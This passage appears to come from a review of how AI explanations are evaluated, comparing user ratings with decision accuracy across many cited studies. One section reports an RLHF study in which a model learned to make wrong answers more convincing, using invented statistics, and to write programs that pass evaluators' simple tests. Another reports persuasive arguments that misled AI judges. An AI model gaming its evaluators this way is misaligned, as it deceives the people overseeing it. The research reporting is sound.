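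One solution is to count only the items on which the person and the model initially disagreed. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, did this with ten datasets containing over 41,000 judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a *d*′ of about 0.43, which means people were poor at telling good advice from bad, and a response bias of +0.63, which means they were reluctant to take advice of either kind.

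Berger and colleagues also examined 16 conditions with explanations, from four of the datasets, and found no clear overall improvement in *d*′. In three of those datasets, participants had not given a first answer, so the researchers had to infer how often they changed their minds by comparing them with a control group.

Many studies report the same information under other names. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes *relative AI reliance* and *relative self-reliance*, which researchers calculate from items where the person and the AI first disagreed and one of them was right. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's right one. Relative self-reliance is the share in which people who started with a right answer kept it when the AI was wrong. In the data from Berger and colleagues, relative AI reliance would be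 34% and relative self-reliance 80%.

Researchers who count only disagreements learn nothing about items on which people agreed with the model from the start. If the person and the model were both wrong, a good explanation might have helped the person notice the mistake, while a persuasive one might have made her more certain of her answer.

If a person follows every one of the model's right answers, her *H* is 100% and her *d*′ is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a standard correction for this, which adds 0.5 to the number followed and 1 to the total. Someone who follows all 14 right answers in a set of 20 items then has an *H* of 14.5/15, or about 97%. Individual scores are still very noisy with so few items, so researchers should combine many people's answers before drawing conclusions.

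### An experiment on persuasive wording

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether more persuasive explanations lead to better or worse decisions. They recruited 320 people online. Half predicted whether a student would pass a class, and the other half whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the individual and a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time.

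A quarter of the participants saw the prediction alone. The others also saw an explanation written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations appeared word by word to encourage people to read them. Each participant judged 20 cases after six practice ones and learned after every answer whether it was correct.

Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive wording would raise reliance and lower accuracy. They found no detectable difference in accuracy between the four groups (*p* = .44), though this doesn't prove that explanations had no effect. If they had none, differences at least this large would occur by chance 44% of the time.

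Reliance differed between the groups (*p* = .03), although the type of explanation accounted for only about 3% of the variation. Reliance didn't increase in the predicted order. People who saw neutral explanations relied on the model significantly more than those who saw the prediction alone. The result for somewhat persuasive explanations was similar but not significant, and reliance tapered off with the extremely persuasive ones. People may have found these unconvincing because they contained exaggerated and manipulative language.

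To find out why higher reliance hadn't improved accuracy, Marusich and colleagues separated the model's right predictions from its wrong ones. All groups followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, but explanations seemed to raise reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, as in the invented example. This finding came from an exploratory analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance, so other studies need to confirm it.

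Two other exploratory results count against persuasive wording. People took longer to answer after reading extremely persuasive explanations, even though timing started only once the whole text had appeared. About 23% of people in the two persuasive groups were more accurate than the model, compared with about 31% in the other two groups, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The experiment is good evidence that explanations can increase reliance without a noticeable gain in accuracy, but weaker evidence about why. Participants didn't answer before seeing the prediction, so we can't calculate how often they changed their answers. The experiment also didn't include a group that saw explanations without real reasons, so the extra reliance could have come from the reasons or just from the presence of fluent text. Participants got feedback after every case, and without it they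 might have followed even more wrong predictions.

### Predicting the model and remembering the explanation

An explanation can teach people how a model works without making them agree with it. To test whether people have learned how the model works, researchers ask them to predict its output on new items.

- prediction gain = share of outputs predicted correctly after seeing explanations − share predicted correctly before

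The first score matters because people can often predict the model's answer by answering the question themselves. If the model is right on 70% of items, someone who knows every correct answer can predict 70% of its outputs without understanding the model. The test should therefore include enough items that the model gets wrong, and leave out the explanations for the new items, since they would usually reveal the model's answer.

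How well people can predict a model's answers is a poor measure of persuasion, because a person who learns exactly when the model fails should follow it less often. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Martens et al. in which people understood a model's reasoning much better when they read short narratives instead of the raw output of a standard explanation method, but the narratives made no difference to whether people agreed with the model.

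Researchers also skip this test because ratings are easier to collect. *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2022) mentions prediction as an option but asks people to rate explanations from 1 to 5, partly because this was one of the most common methods in the field.

Researchers can also remove the explanation before testing what people understand, because participants who can still see it can answer questions about it by copying.

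- comprehension gain = test score of people who saw explanations − test score of people who didn't, with no explanations on screen for either group

Nunes and Jannach list a similar measure, the "learning score", in their review. Some questions should be about new cases, because people can answer questions about old cases from memory. Shymanski and colleagues did this in their test on Social Security. For the lightning claim, a researcher could ask whether a tall mast is likely to be struck more than once.

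People can understand an explanation without believing it. A participant could correctly explain why a model predicts the same path for every storm and still think the prediction is nonsense. A low comprehension score is also hard to interpret without a second test, because the participant may never have understood the explanation or may have understood it and then forgotten it.

### The exposure delta

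Many questions that recommender systems answer, such as which film to watch, have no correct answer. Researchers who study these systems therefore compare people's initial judgements with their judgements once they know more.

- exposure delta = judgement made from the explanation − judgement made with full information

Suppose someone reads that people with similar tastes loved a film and expects to give it 4 stars, but gives it 2.5 after watching. The delta is 1.5, so the explanation oversold the film. A negative delta would mean that it undersold the film. The exposure delta concerns a single explanation, so it is unrelated to the exposure effect, which concerns explanations people saw earlier.

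The same method works for factual claims if people can later read the evidence. If someone gives the model's verdict an 85% chance of being right after reading its explanation, then lowers that to 60% after reading the sources, their delta is 25 points.

Nunes and Jannach trace the method to Bilgic and Mooney, but in one table they describe the delta as the difference between scores given before and after an explanation, which measures the explanation's influence rather than its effectiveness. *Knowledge-aware Autoencoders for Explainable Recommender Sytems* (2018) measures the two separately. It measures persuasiveness by comparing people's ratings of a film before and after the explanation, and effectiveness by comparing their ratings after the explanation with their ratings after the trailer. An explanation that raises someone's rating from 3 to 4 has persuaded her, and if she still gives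 the film a 4 after the trailer, the explanation was also accurate.

Large errors in opposite directions can cancel out, leaving an average delta close to zero. In *Concentrating on the Impact* (2023), one type of explanation had an average delta of 0.2 in one domain, −0.3 in another and −0.1 overall. Researchers can avoid this by averaging the absolute values of the differences, but then they can't tell overselling from underselling.

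Sharma and Cosley (2013), in *Do Social Explanations Work?*, used the same idea to study explanations such as "7 of your friends like this". They showed 237 people artists they didn't know, each with one of five such explanations, and asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they were to check out the artist. An average of five days later, 175 of them listened to songs by some of the same artists, without the explanations, and rated how much they liked the songs.

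The correlation between the two ratings was only 0.17, so people's interest after reading an explanation poorly predicted whether they would enjoy the music. The type of explanation affected the ratings people gave before listening, with an average likelihood of 2.71 when it named a close friend and gave the number of other friends who liked the artist, compared with 2.08 when it named a random friend. After people had listened, the averages for these two types were 4.63 and 4.57, and ratings did not differ significantly among the five types of explanation.

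The explanations seem to have influenced people's curiosity, with an effect that later wore off, though the second stage could easily have missed a small lasting effect because it had 835 ratings compared with 4,458 in the first. Sharma and Cosley also asked two different questions. Subtracting one answer from the other would give a meaningless delta of about −2, because people can have little interest in looking up an artist and still enjoy the songs.

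In *Explaining Reputation Assessments* (2020), Nunes, Taylor and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the same question twice. They showed 30 computer science students rankings of three fictional delivery companies, along with either written arguments for the ranking or a table of scores. The students rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that they would have ranked the companies in the same order. They then saw full information about prices, delivery times and the chance of damage, and rated their agreement again.

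The two ratings differed by an average of 1.75 to 1.97 points in absolute value, depending on how the system calculated and explained the ranking, but the differences between these versions were not statistically significant. Students switched from agreeing to disagreeing more often than the reverse, which suggests that both the arguments and the scores had persuaded them to accept rankings they would otherwise have rejected.

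The size of that effect is uncertain. Most students agreed at first, so agreement had more room to fall than to rise. Nunes and colleagues also had no group that rated the ranking without an explanation, and some students would probably have agreed with it anyway before seeing the full information.

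## When ratings and performance disagree

Researchers who collect both ratings and performance scores can compare them in two ways. They can check whether the explanation with the higher average rating also leads to the higher average score, which matters to anyone choosing between two explanations. They can also check whether the people who give higher ratings get higher scores.

Ratings can correlate with test scores from person to person even if a useful explanation and a useless one get the same average rating. This can easily happen when people see their own scores before they rate anything, because those who did well may give generous ratings and those who did badly may give harsh ones.

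### Experiments that took both measures

The Social Security experiment by Shymanski and colleagues allows both comparisons. They divided 189 people equally into three groups, which received useful explanations, empty ones or none. For someone who should claim at 70, the empty explanation was that claiming at 70 brings the most money in the long run. The useful one was that this person will live a long time and should claim later to get higher monthly payments.

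On the test, people who had practised with useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those who had practised with empty ones (*p* = .003). People who had practised without explanations missed it by 2.87 years on average. This was not significantly worse than the result for the group with useful explanations, but they earned significantly less bonus money for accuracy.

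Satisfaction with the AI agent was almost identical for useful and empty explanations (*p* = .84). However, two of the three statements averaged into that score were about enjoying the agent or working with it, and an explanation can teach people about pensions without being enjoyable. Three other statements were about whether the explanations had helped people understand. Judging by the reported test statistics, the useful explanations scored about 0.4 points higher on these, on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not significant (*p* = .09).

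Participants who were more satisfied with the practice session tended to make smaller errors on the test (correlation between satisfaction and error: −.39). But they filled in the survey after the test, which had shown them their error and bonus after every answer, so many were probably rating their own results.

In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged eight claims with help from a language model that was right about half of them. One group saw explanations of the model's verdict, another saw explanations of why the model was certain or uncertain, and a third saw text that only restated the verdict and the model's certainty. Everyone could open the two documents the verdict was based on, and then chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

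| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | Verdict restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated usefulness (1–7) | 5.12 | 4.98 | 4.70 |
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Truth sensitivity | 36.6 points | 39.3 points | 37.3 points |

People rated explanations of the verdict as significantly more useful than restatements of it (*p* = .01). But their decisions did not differ detectably between the three groups, and truth sensitivity was nearly the same in all of them.

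The explanations may still have been useful, as the ratings suggested, because they saved people some reading. Among people who saw only a restated verdict, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups. A measure of whether people used the verdict would not capture this benefit.

The usefulness ratings also partly reflected the verdict itself. People who saw only a restatement, which gave no reasons, rated it 5.16 when the model was right and 4.24 when it was wrong.

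The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this experiment, so its figures on familiarity and reliance come from the same participants. One of those figures is a doubtful correlation of +.425, across all participants, between trust in the system and how often people used its verdicts. Warren and colleagues also report negative correlations within each of the three groups. The groups barely differed in trust or in their use of the verdicts, so these results are very hard to reconcile, and one may have the wrong sign.

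In the studies so far, either ratings or performance changed while the other didn't. They can also move in opposite directions. *Graphionale* (2026) compared diagrams of a language model's reasoning with reasoning written as text, and found that people were more satisfied with the format that led to worse performance. On verbal problems, the diagrams made people less likely to trust the model too much and better at correcting its errors, but satisfaction was 0.76 points lower than with text. On visual puzzles, the diagrams made people worse at judging when to trust the model, but satisfaction was 0.74 points higher.

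### A test with AI judges

Some developers use models as judges of other models' answers. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether ratings of rhetoric predict how far such judges are misled. Because the experiment tested only models, it can suggest what to look for in a human study but can't show how people would respond.

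Cai and colleagues had fourteen models judge answers to questions about images. The models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers shown without an explanation. When the answers came with supporting arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques, the rejection rate fell to 29.9%. Plain justifications had almost the same effect, lowering it to 29.7%.

Three language models rated each argument from 1 to 5 for how much persuasive rhetoric it contained. Across the 41 techniques, these ratings had a correlation of zero with the fall in rejections. Arguments that used threats had the highest rating, and arguments packed with information had the lowest. When the model writing the arguments could see the image, these two kinds reduced rejections by 15.2 and 14.4 points respectively.

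The ratings may have failed to predict effectiveness because the techniques didn't really differ in it. The judges agreed poorly about which techniques worked best, with an agreement coefficient of about .14. But the average over 14 judges has a reliability of 14 × .14 / (1 + 13 × .14) = .70, by the formula for Cronbach's alpha, so a strong relationship should have been visible. A weak one could have gone unnoticed, because with only 41 techniques the result is compatible with a true correlation of up to about .3 in either direction.

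The rating question probably matters more. The raters scored how much rhetoric a text contained beyond its description of the evidence, and a text can contain a lot of rhetoric without being convincing. Researchers who want ratings to predict persuasion should at least ask raters how convincing the text is.

### Earlier studies of AI explanations

In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal looked at whether ratings predict understanding. Their 32 students predicted the outputs of models that classified film reviews or people's incomes. Half of those outputs were wrong. Each student saw one of five kinds of explanation, and some took a second test with another kind.

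For the income model, the highest-rated explanations came from LIME, a method that lists how much each fact about a person counted towards the output. They had an average rating of 5.36 out of 7 and also improved people's predictions the most, by 11 percentage points. Explanations that combined several methods had the second-highest average rating, 5.10, but improved predictions by only 0.3 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

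Hase and Bansal also tested whether people predicted better when they rated an explanation more highly. For film reviews, they estimated that a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 points in the chance of a correct prediction. That range includes zero, but its upper end would be a strong relationship. If each step on the scale added 5.2 points, people would be about 30 points more accurate with explanations they rated 7 than with those they rated 1. Hase and Bansal rightly say that they haven't shown there is no association. Six years later, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* found only weak correlations.

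In a larger experiment by Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), reported in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 286 people answered 14 questions about imaginary people with advice from a virtual agent. The agent was right on nine of the questions. Each participant saw one of seven kinds of explanation or none, then completed a 30-question survey about how explainable the agent was. Survey scores correlated at .56 with trust in the agent but only .15 with accuracy, so they accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust and 2% of the variation in accuracy.

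People also rated some kinds of explanation higher than others. Out of a possible 210 points, they gave 177 to explanations of how the scenario would have to change for the agent to prefer another answer, and 145 to tables of probabilities. But neither accuracy nor the number of suggestions people accepted differed significantly between any of the groups.

People who saw no explanations gave an average rating of 158 points, higher than people who saw probabilities, even though many of the survey's statements were about "the explanations". These participants may have been rating their general impression of the agent. Silva and colleagues conclude that explainability improves performance, but a correlation of .15 is weak support. Good results could also have raised the ratings, because participants saw the correct answer and their running score after every question.

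Ratings of persuasiveness can fail in a similar way. Zhong and Negre (2024), in *Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems*, collected 147 responses to six styles of film recommendation. People rated a film after seeing only the explanation, then again after reading the film's details. The first rating minus the second is the exposure delta, which is positive if the explanation oversold the film. People also rated how persuasive each style was.

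| Explanation | Rated persuasiveness (1–5) | First rating minus second |
|---|---|---|
| It is similar to films you have watched | 3.52 | −0.18 |
| People with similar tastes gave it this average rating | 3.30 | 0.10 |
| It suits your mood, health, location and the weather | 3.24 | −0.01 |
| It has this director or actor | 3.20 | −0.02 |
| This share of users rated it above 4 | 3.18 | 0.11 |
| All users gave it this average rating | 3.01 | 0.30 |

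In Zhong and Negre's study, the style that people rated most persuasive had the lowest measured score, and the style they rated least persuasive had the highest. The rank correlation between ratings and scores was −.77. The scores did not differ significantly between styles, however, so this result does not establish that higher ratings go with lower scores. Zhong and Negre also had no rating from before the explanation, so they measured overselling rather than the persuasion effect. The style that displayed an average may have scored highest simply because it gave people a number to copy.

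The best-known case concerns a model trained to win approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* gave evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. They rated their confidence that the output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. The table shows how often they approved incorrect outputs.

| Task and training signal | Before training | After training |
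|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Chandna and colleagues later found that the training software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was not given the stories. Under those conditions, a model can learn to sound right without getting much better at answering correctly. When they repaired the setup with general preferences and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

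They did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The original evaluators approved more wrong answers from the trained models. Whatever caused the models to write that way, the experiment is still a useful example of approval rising without an increase in correctness.

### Ratings of persuasive messages

Communication researchers had the same problem long before AI explanations. People who design health campaigns often show draft messages to an audience and ask how persuasive they are. In *The Relationship Between the Perceived and Actual Effectiveness of Persuasive Messages* (2007), Dillard, Weber and Vail combined 40 studies and found an average correlation of .41 between these ratings and the messages' measured effects.

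In *Message Pretesting Using Assessments of Expected or Perceived Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe (2018) examined 151 pairs of messages. The message with the higher rating was actually more persuasive in 58% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. If ratings and effects follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, then:

- chance that the higher-rated message is better = ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π

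A correlation of .41 gives a success rate of only 63%, and a success rate of 58% corresponds to a correlation of about .25. Even a respectable correlation therefore helps little in choosing between two messages. A correlation across people who all saw the same message may not help at all, because people who already agreed with the message may both rate it as persuasive and report agreement afterwards.

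Other researchers defended ratings. Cappella argued in *Perceived Message Effectiveness Meets the Requirements of a Reliable, Valid, and Efficient Measure of Persuasiveness* (2018) that they are a sound and efficient way to test messages. Noar, Barker and Yzer objected in *Measurement and Design Heterogeneity in Perceived Message Effectiveness Studies* (2018) that the research mixes very different questions and designs, so a good rating question could do better than the average of good and bad ones.

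The measured effects are also uncertain. If two messages are about equally persuasive, an experiment can easily rank the wrong one higher, and a correct rating will then count as a mistake. So the 58% figure probably understates how well ratings predict the true effects. Ratings still seem better suited to discarding terrible drafts than to choosing between two decent ones.

### Why the measures differ

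*Fluency* is how easy a text is to follow. People tend to take ease as a sign of truth, so a fluent explanation can get a high rating without helping anyone answer correctly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the model before RLHF sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators could easily spot. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and it supported some of them with invented statistics.

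The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, so fluency doesn't explain the results for programs. They passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote. Approval can mislead whenever people use a check that bad outputs can pass.

People also often think they understand something better than they do. This *illusion of understanding* can last until someone asks them to use what they know. Shymanski and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Chromik et al. in which people rated their own understanding lower after taking a test. Researchers can check for the illusion by asking people to rate their understanding before and after a test, without telling them their scores.

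Correcting a misunderstanding may therefore lower ratings. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tested explanations showing how much each input had influenced a model's output. When the researchers also told people what such an explanation does and doesn't cover, people rated it as significantly less detailed, even though they had more information. Ratings were higher when a conversational guide provided further information.

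*Ceiling effects* occur when scores are so high that they have little room to rise. If people get 95% of questions right without help, even a perfect explanation can add only 5 percentage points, though it may still get much better ratings than a poor one. Ratings can also be too high to show which explanation helps most, as when people give every one a 6 or 7.

Unreliable measures make correlations look weaker than they are. The standard formula is:

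- observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the score)

Unreliable measures lower the observed correlation between ratings and performance. If the true correlation is .6, a single rating has a reliability of .4 and a short test has a reliability of .5, the observed correlation will be about .6 × √(.4 × .5) = .27. A researcher might conclude that ratings are nearly useless when the correlation is low because she used one question and a short test. Silva and colleagues kept their results on agreement out of the main text because those results came from a single question. *Learning from How Users Interpret* likewise treats its three ratings as separate indicators, not as a validated scale.

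However, low reliability can't explain every disagreement between ratings and performance. Random error doesn't change the expected average rating, so in a large enough study it can't give the higher average rating to the worse diagram or the less useful explanation.

Ratings and performance sometimes differ without conflicting, because they measure different things. If an explanation clearly shows that a model has misread a document, a participant could rate the explanation highly for clarity and sensibly reject the model's answer. In that case, low agreement with the model would be a success. Performance measures can also diverge, as when Marusich and colleagues found higher reliance without a detectable gain in accuracy.

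### When a test for equivalence fails

Before explaining why ratings stayed flat while performance rose, researchers need to check that the ratings were flat. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because a small study may miss a large difference. An *equivalence test* checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin the researchers consider unimportant.

Shymanski and colleagues used a margin of half a point on the seven-point scale, so an interval passes only if it lies entirely between −0.5 and 0.5. The intervals below are reconstructed from their test statistics. Positive numbers mean that useful explanations were rated higher than empty ones.

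| Rating | Estimated difference | 90% interval | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the agent | 0.05 | −0.39 to 0.49 | Passed |
| Satisfaction with the practice | 0.33 | −0.09 to 0.75 | Failed |
| Explanatory power | 0.44 | 0.01 to 0.88 | Failed |

After the second result, they write that the groups were "not equally satisfied with their practice experiences", but a failed equivalence test does not show a difference. The interval for satisfaction with the practice includes both zero and differences larger than half a point, and the ordinary test also found no significant difference (*p* = .45), so the study was too small to determine whether satisfaction differed. Only the ratings of the agent, which narrowly passed the equivalence test, support their claim that people found useful and empty explanations equally satisfying.

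In the performance results, Warren and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the three groups used the model's verdict, but a modest difference could still exist.

### What to check next

In the table below, "up" and "down" mean a clear change compared with people who saw no explanation, and "flat" means the result passed an equivalence test. If a result fits none of these, the next step is to collect more data. "Performance" means accuracy or truth sensitivity, not reliance.

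| Ratings | Performance | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | The explanation helps, or people saw their scores before rating it | Collect ratings before giving any feedback |
| Up | Flat | The text is fluent, people overestimate their understanding, the task is too easy, or the explanation only saves effort | Test understanding with the explanation removed, add harder items, and record time spent and sources opened |
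| Up | Down | The explanation persuades people to accept wrong answers | Compare how often people follow right and wrong answers |
| Flat | Up | The rating question is about something else, is unreliable, or gets high scores for every explanation | Ask several specific questions about whether the explanation helped |
| Flat | Flat | The explanation has no effect, people didn't read it, or neither measure is sensitive enough | Check that people read it, and see whether both measures detect an explanation already known to help |
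| Flat | Down | The explanation misleads or distracts people without their noticing | Find the items on which errors increased and ask people how they reached their answers |
| Down | Up | The explanation takes effort to use or reveals how little people understood | Ask about effort and usefulness separately, then test whether the gain lasts |

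## How explanations seen earlier change later ratings

The participant who judged the lightning claim had already read twenty explanations from the same system. The exposure effect of those explanations is a single number, but at least six processes could contribute to it, some raising agreement and others lowering it. If a study finds no exposure effect, the earlier explanations may not have influenced agreement, or two opposing effects may have cancelled out.

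| Route | How earlier explanations act | Effect on later agreement | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | A claim feels truer because it is familiar | Up, if the same claim or reason returns | Trivia, headlines and opinions |
| First impressions (anchoring) | Early outputs shape people's view of the system | Up after a good start, down after a bad one | AI explanations, with mixed results |
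| Contrast | People compare each explanation with the ones before it | Down after good explanations, up after bad ones | Inferred from how people use rating scales |
| Learning the task | People pick up facts that they can use themselves | Up when the model is right and down when it is wrong, if the facts are true | AI explanations |
| Consistency | People repeat an earlier answer | Towards whatever they answered before | Inferred from trivia statements |
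| Explaining an outcome | Having a reason for something makes it seem likelier | Up, for claims explained earlier | Inferred from people who wrote their own explanations |

### The same claim, the same system or any explanation

An experienced rater may have seen an explanation of the same claim, explanations of other claims by the same system, or only explanations from another AI. Repetition, consistency and the effect of explaining an outcome matter mainly when the claim is the same, while first impressions matter when the system is the same. Contrast and learning can also affect ratings of a different system's explanations, because a fact about lightning, for example, is equally useful whichever system supplied it.

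Explanations may also make people more trusting. The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) reports that some studies find people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, regardless of its content. Someone who has formed that impression of one chatbot might extend it to the next, although the survey does not report this.

Researchers can separate these kinds of exposure by changing one thing at a time. In an invented example, raters who have seen no explanations agree with 50% of recommendations shown without one. Other raters read twenty explanations from one system and then judge the following kinds of recommendations, also shown without explanations.

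| Item | Agreement |
|---|---|
| New claim, unfamiliar system | 53% |
| New claim, same system | 62% |
| Claim explained earlier, same system | 67% |

Reading explanations of any kind has added 3 points to later ratings. Reading them from this system has added another 9, and reading one about this claim has added 5 more. A company that reused its test claims would measure an exposure effect of 17 points, or 12 if it used new claims.

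The comparison works only if participants believe the unfamiliar system is a different one, and a new name on the same screen may not convince them. The 9 points attributed to the system would also include any effect of what participants had learned from its record.

### Claims and reasons that come back

People tend to rate statements they have seen before as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for small studies with disappointing results that appeared to be missing. If half of people would accept a claim when it is new to them, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 64% when they have seen it before,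 assuming belief follows a normal curve.

The effect grows with repetition. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that the more often people had seen a statement, the truer they thought it was. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* lists experiments that found the effect after delays of minutes, weeks and months, for false statements as well as true ones.

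These experiments didn't use AI explanations, and their results should apply to explanations only when the explanations repeat something. Ye and colleagues cite an argument that the repeated statement has to keep the same meaning. Reading twenty explanations about storms, vaccines and taxes therefore shouldn't make a new claim about goldfish feel familiar. But a system may well repeat the same reason, such as "no reliable source supports this", and that reason could become more convincing each time.

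Asking people to rate every item may largely prevent this. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* describes an experiment by Brashier et al. in which some people first rated how interesting statements were, while others rated how true they were. The illusory truth effect later appeared only among those who had rated interest. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* suggests this may be because people who judge a statement store a "true" or "false" tag with it and can retrieve the tag later.

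A study that asks people to rate their agreement with every claim may therefore underestimate how much repetition matters in ordinary use, since people rarely rate what a chatbot tells them. Even in the study, participants usually judge only the answer. Repetition could still make the reasons for it more believable, because participants weren't asked whether those reasons were true.

Stored tags would also make people consistent. A participant who accepted a claim the first time may accept it again because she remembers accepting it, even if she has forgotten why. This raises agreement among people who agreed at first and lowers it among those who didn't, which complicates studies that reuse claims to see whether people have changed their minds.

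Having a reason for a claim may affect later ratings more than having seen the claim before. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews experiments in which people explained why something might be true, or imagined that it was, and then considered it more likely. Koehler proposes that people who explain a claim temporarily treat it as true, and then find it hard to see the evidence any other way. People in these experiments typically came up with the explanation themselves. Reading an AI's explanation takes less effort, so its effect could be weaker.

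This process is part of the persuasion effect while the explanation is on the screen. It contributes to the exposure effect if the claim appears again later as a recommendation without an explanation. To separate it from the effect of repetition alone, a researcher could first show the claim with an explanation to half the participants and with only the verdict to the other half. The claim would then be equally familiar to both groups, but only the first would have read a reason for it.

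### First impressions of a system

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, tested first impressions with a system that searched cooking videos for actions and objects. They had 110 students use it to check whether kitchen staff followed rules such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards". Four rules involved things the system detected well, and four involved things it often got wrong. Some students started with the system's strengths and others with its weaknesses. About half of each group also saw explanations, which showed the video segments behind each result and the system's confidence in what it had detected.

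Students who started with the system's strengths made more mistakes about the rules than those who started with its weaknesses, and the order accounted for about 6% of the variation in mistakes. But those who started with the weaknesses underestimated how well the system detected the things it was good at. Nourani and colleagues concluded that seeing the strengths first had made people rely on the system too much.

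They inferred this from the mistakes and from students' own reports of how much they had used the explanations, without counting how often students accepted a wrong search result. Tiredness is another possible cause. Students who started with the strengths reached the hardest rules at the end of a roughly 20-minute task, while the other students were still fresh when they did those rules.

Explanations had no detectable effect on mistakes, and the order seemed to matter about as much with them as without them, although 110 people are too few to rule out a modest difference. Students who had seen explanations predicted the system's output correctly 59.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for those who hadn't. Those who had seen explanations were nevertheless more confident.

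In a 2020 study, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan found no order effect on trust. People's impressions of a simulated face detector did not differ significantly whether it got better, stayed the same or got worse over three rounds. However, they only asked people what they thought of the system, whereas the 2021 experiment also measured mistakes, so order might affect what people do without affecting what they report.

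Pesenti and colleagues measured both in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*. In their first experiment, 359 people saw 40 blurred photographs, each with a box that a model had supposedly placed around a face. They had six seconds to confirm each box or drag it to the right place. The model was right on 60% of the photographs for everyone, but its errors came mostly early for some people, mostly late for others and evenly throughout for the rest.

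The experiment measured agreement from participants' behaviour, as the share of the model's box that overlapped with their final box. The table shows average agreement with wrongly placed boxes, along with participants' seven-point ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness.

| When errors came | Model accuracy, first half → second half | Agreement, easy images | Agreement, hard images | Questionnaire |
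|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly early | 40% → 80% | 0.14 | 0.19 | 3.06 |
| Evenly | 60% → 60% | 0.15 | 0.24 | 3.11 |
| Mostly late | 80% → 40% | 0.13 | 0.24 | 3.13 |

Half of the wrong boxes overlapped the correct position by a quarter, and the other half missed it completely. Someone who corrected all of them perfectly would therefore have an agreement score of about 0.125. On easy images, all three groups scored close to that. On hard images, people stayed closer to the model's wrong answer, but less so if most of the errors had come early. The questionnaire showed no difference between the groups (*p* = .909), so people appeared unaware of the effect.

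People who saw the errors late scored 0.24, the same as people who saw them spread evenly. In this experiment, seeing errors early seems to have made people more careful, but seeing them late didn't make people more reliant. Nourani and colleagues concluded otherwise, but they had no group with evenly spread errors, so they couldn't tell which of their two groups had changed.

A weakness of the first experiment is that the groups saw the wrong boxes at different times. Many of the judgements behind the 0.19 came from the first half, when people had had little practice. Pesenti and colleagues ran a cleaner test in a second experiment, giving 354 people different histories and then the same items. In the first session, the model was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. After a five-second pause for a supposed update, everyone saw the same 40 images, on which the model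 was right 60% of the time.

Average agreement in the first session, across right and wrong boxes together, was 0.42, 0.57 and 0.70, in order of the model's accuracy. In the second session it was 0.63, 0.62 and 0.61, and the earlier session had no significant effect. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed. But everyone heard about an update, so it is unclear whether the first session would have had a lasting effect without the announcement.

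In the second session, a contrast effect would have opposed the effect of first impressions. People used to a model that was right 40% of the time should have been more impressed by 60% than people used to 80%. The averages fall in that order, but the gap of 0.02 could easily be due to chance. The two effects could also have cancelled each other out.

Contrast probably affects ratings of quality more than judgements of truth. After ten terrible explanations, a reader may rate a mediocre one 6 out of 7 but has no more reason to believe the claim it supports. If earlier explanations change people's ratings but not their decisions, a likely cause is that people are using the scale differently. Neither Nourani and colleagues nor Pesenti and colleagues could test this, because they didn't ask people to rate the quality of each explanation.

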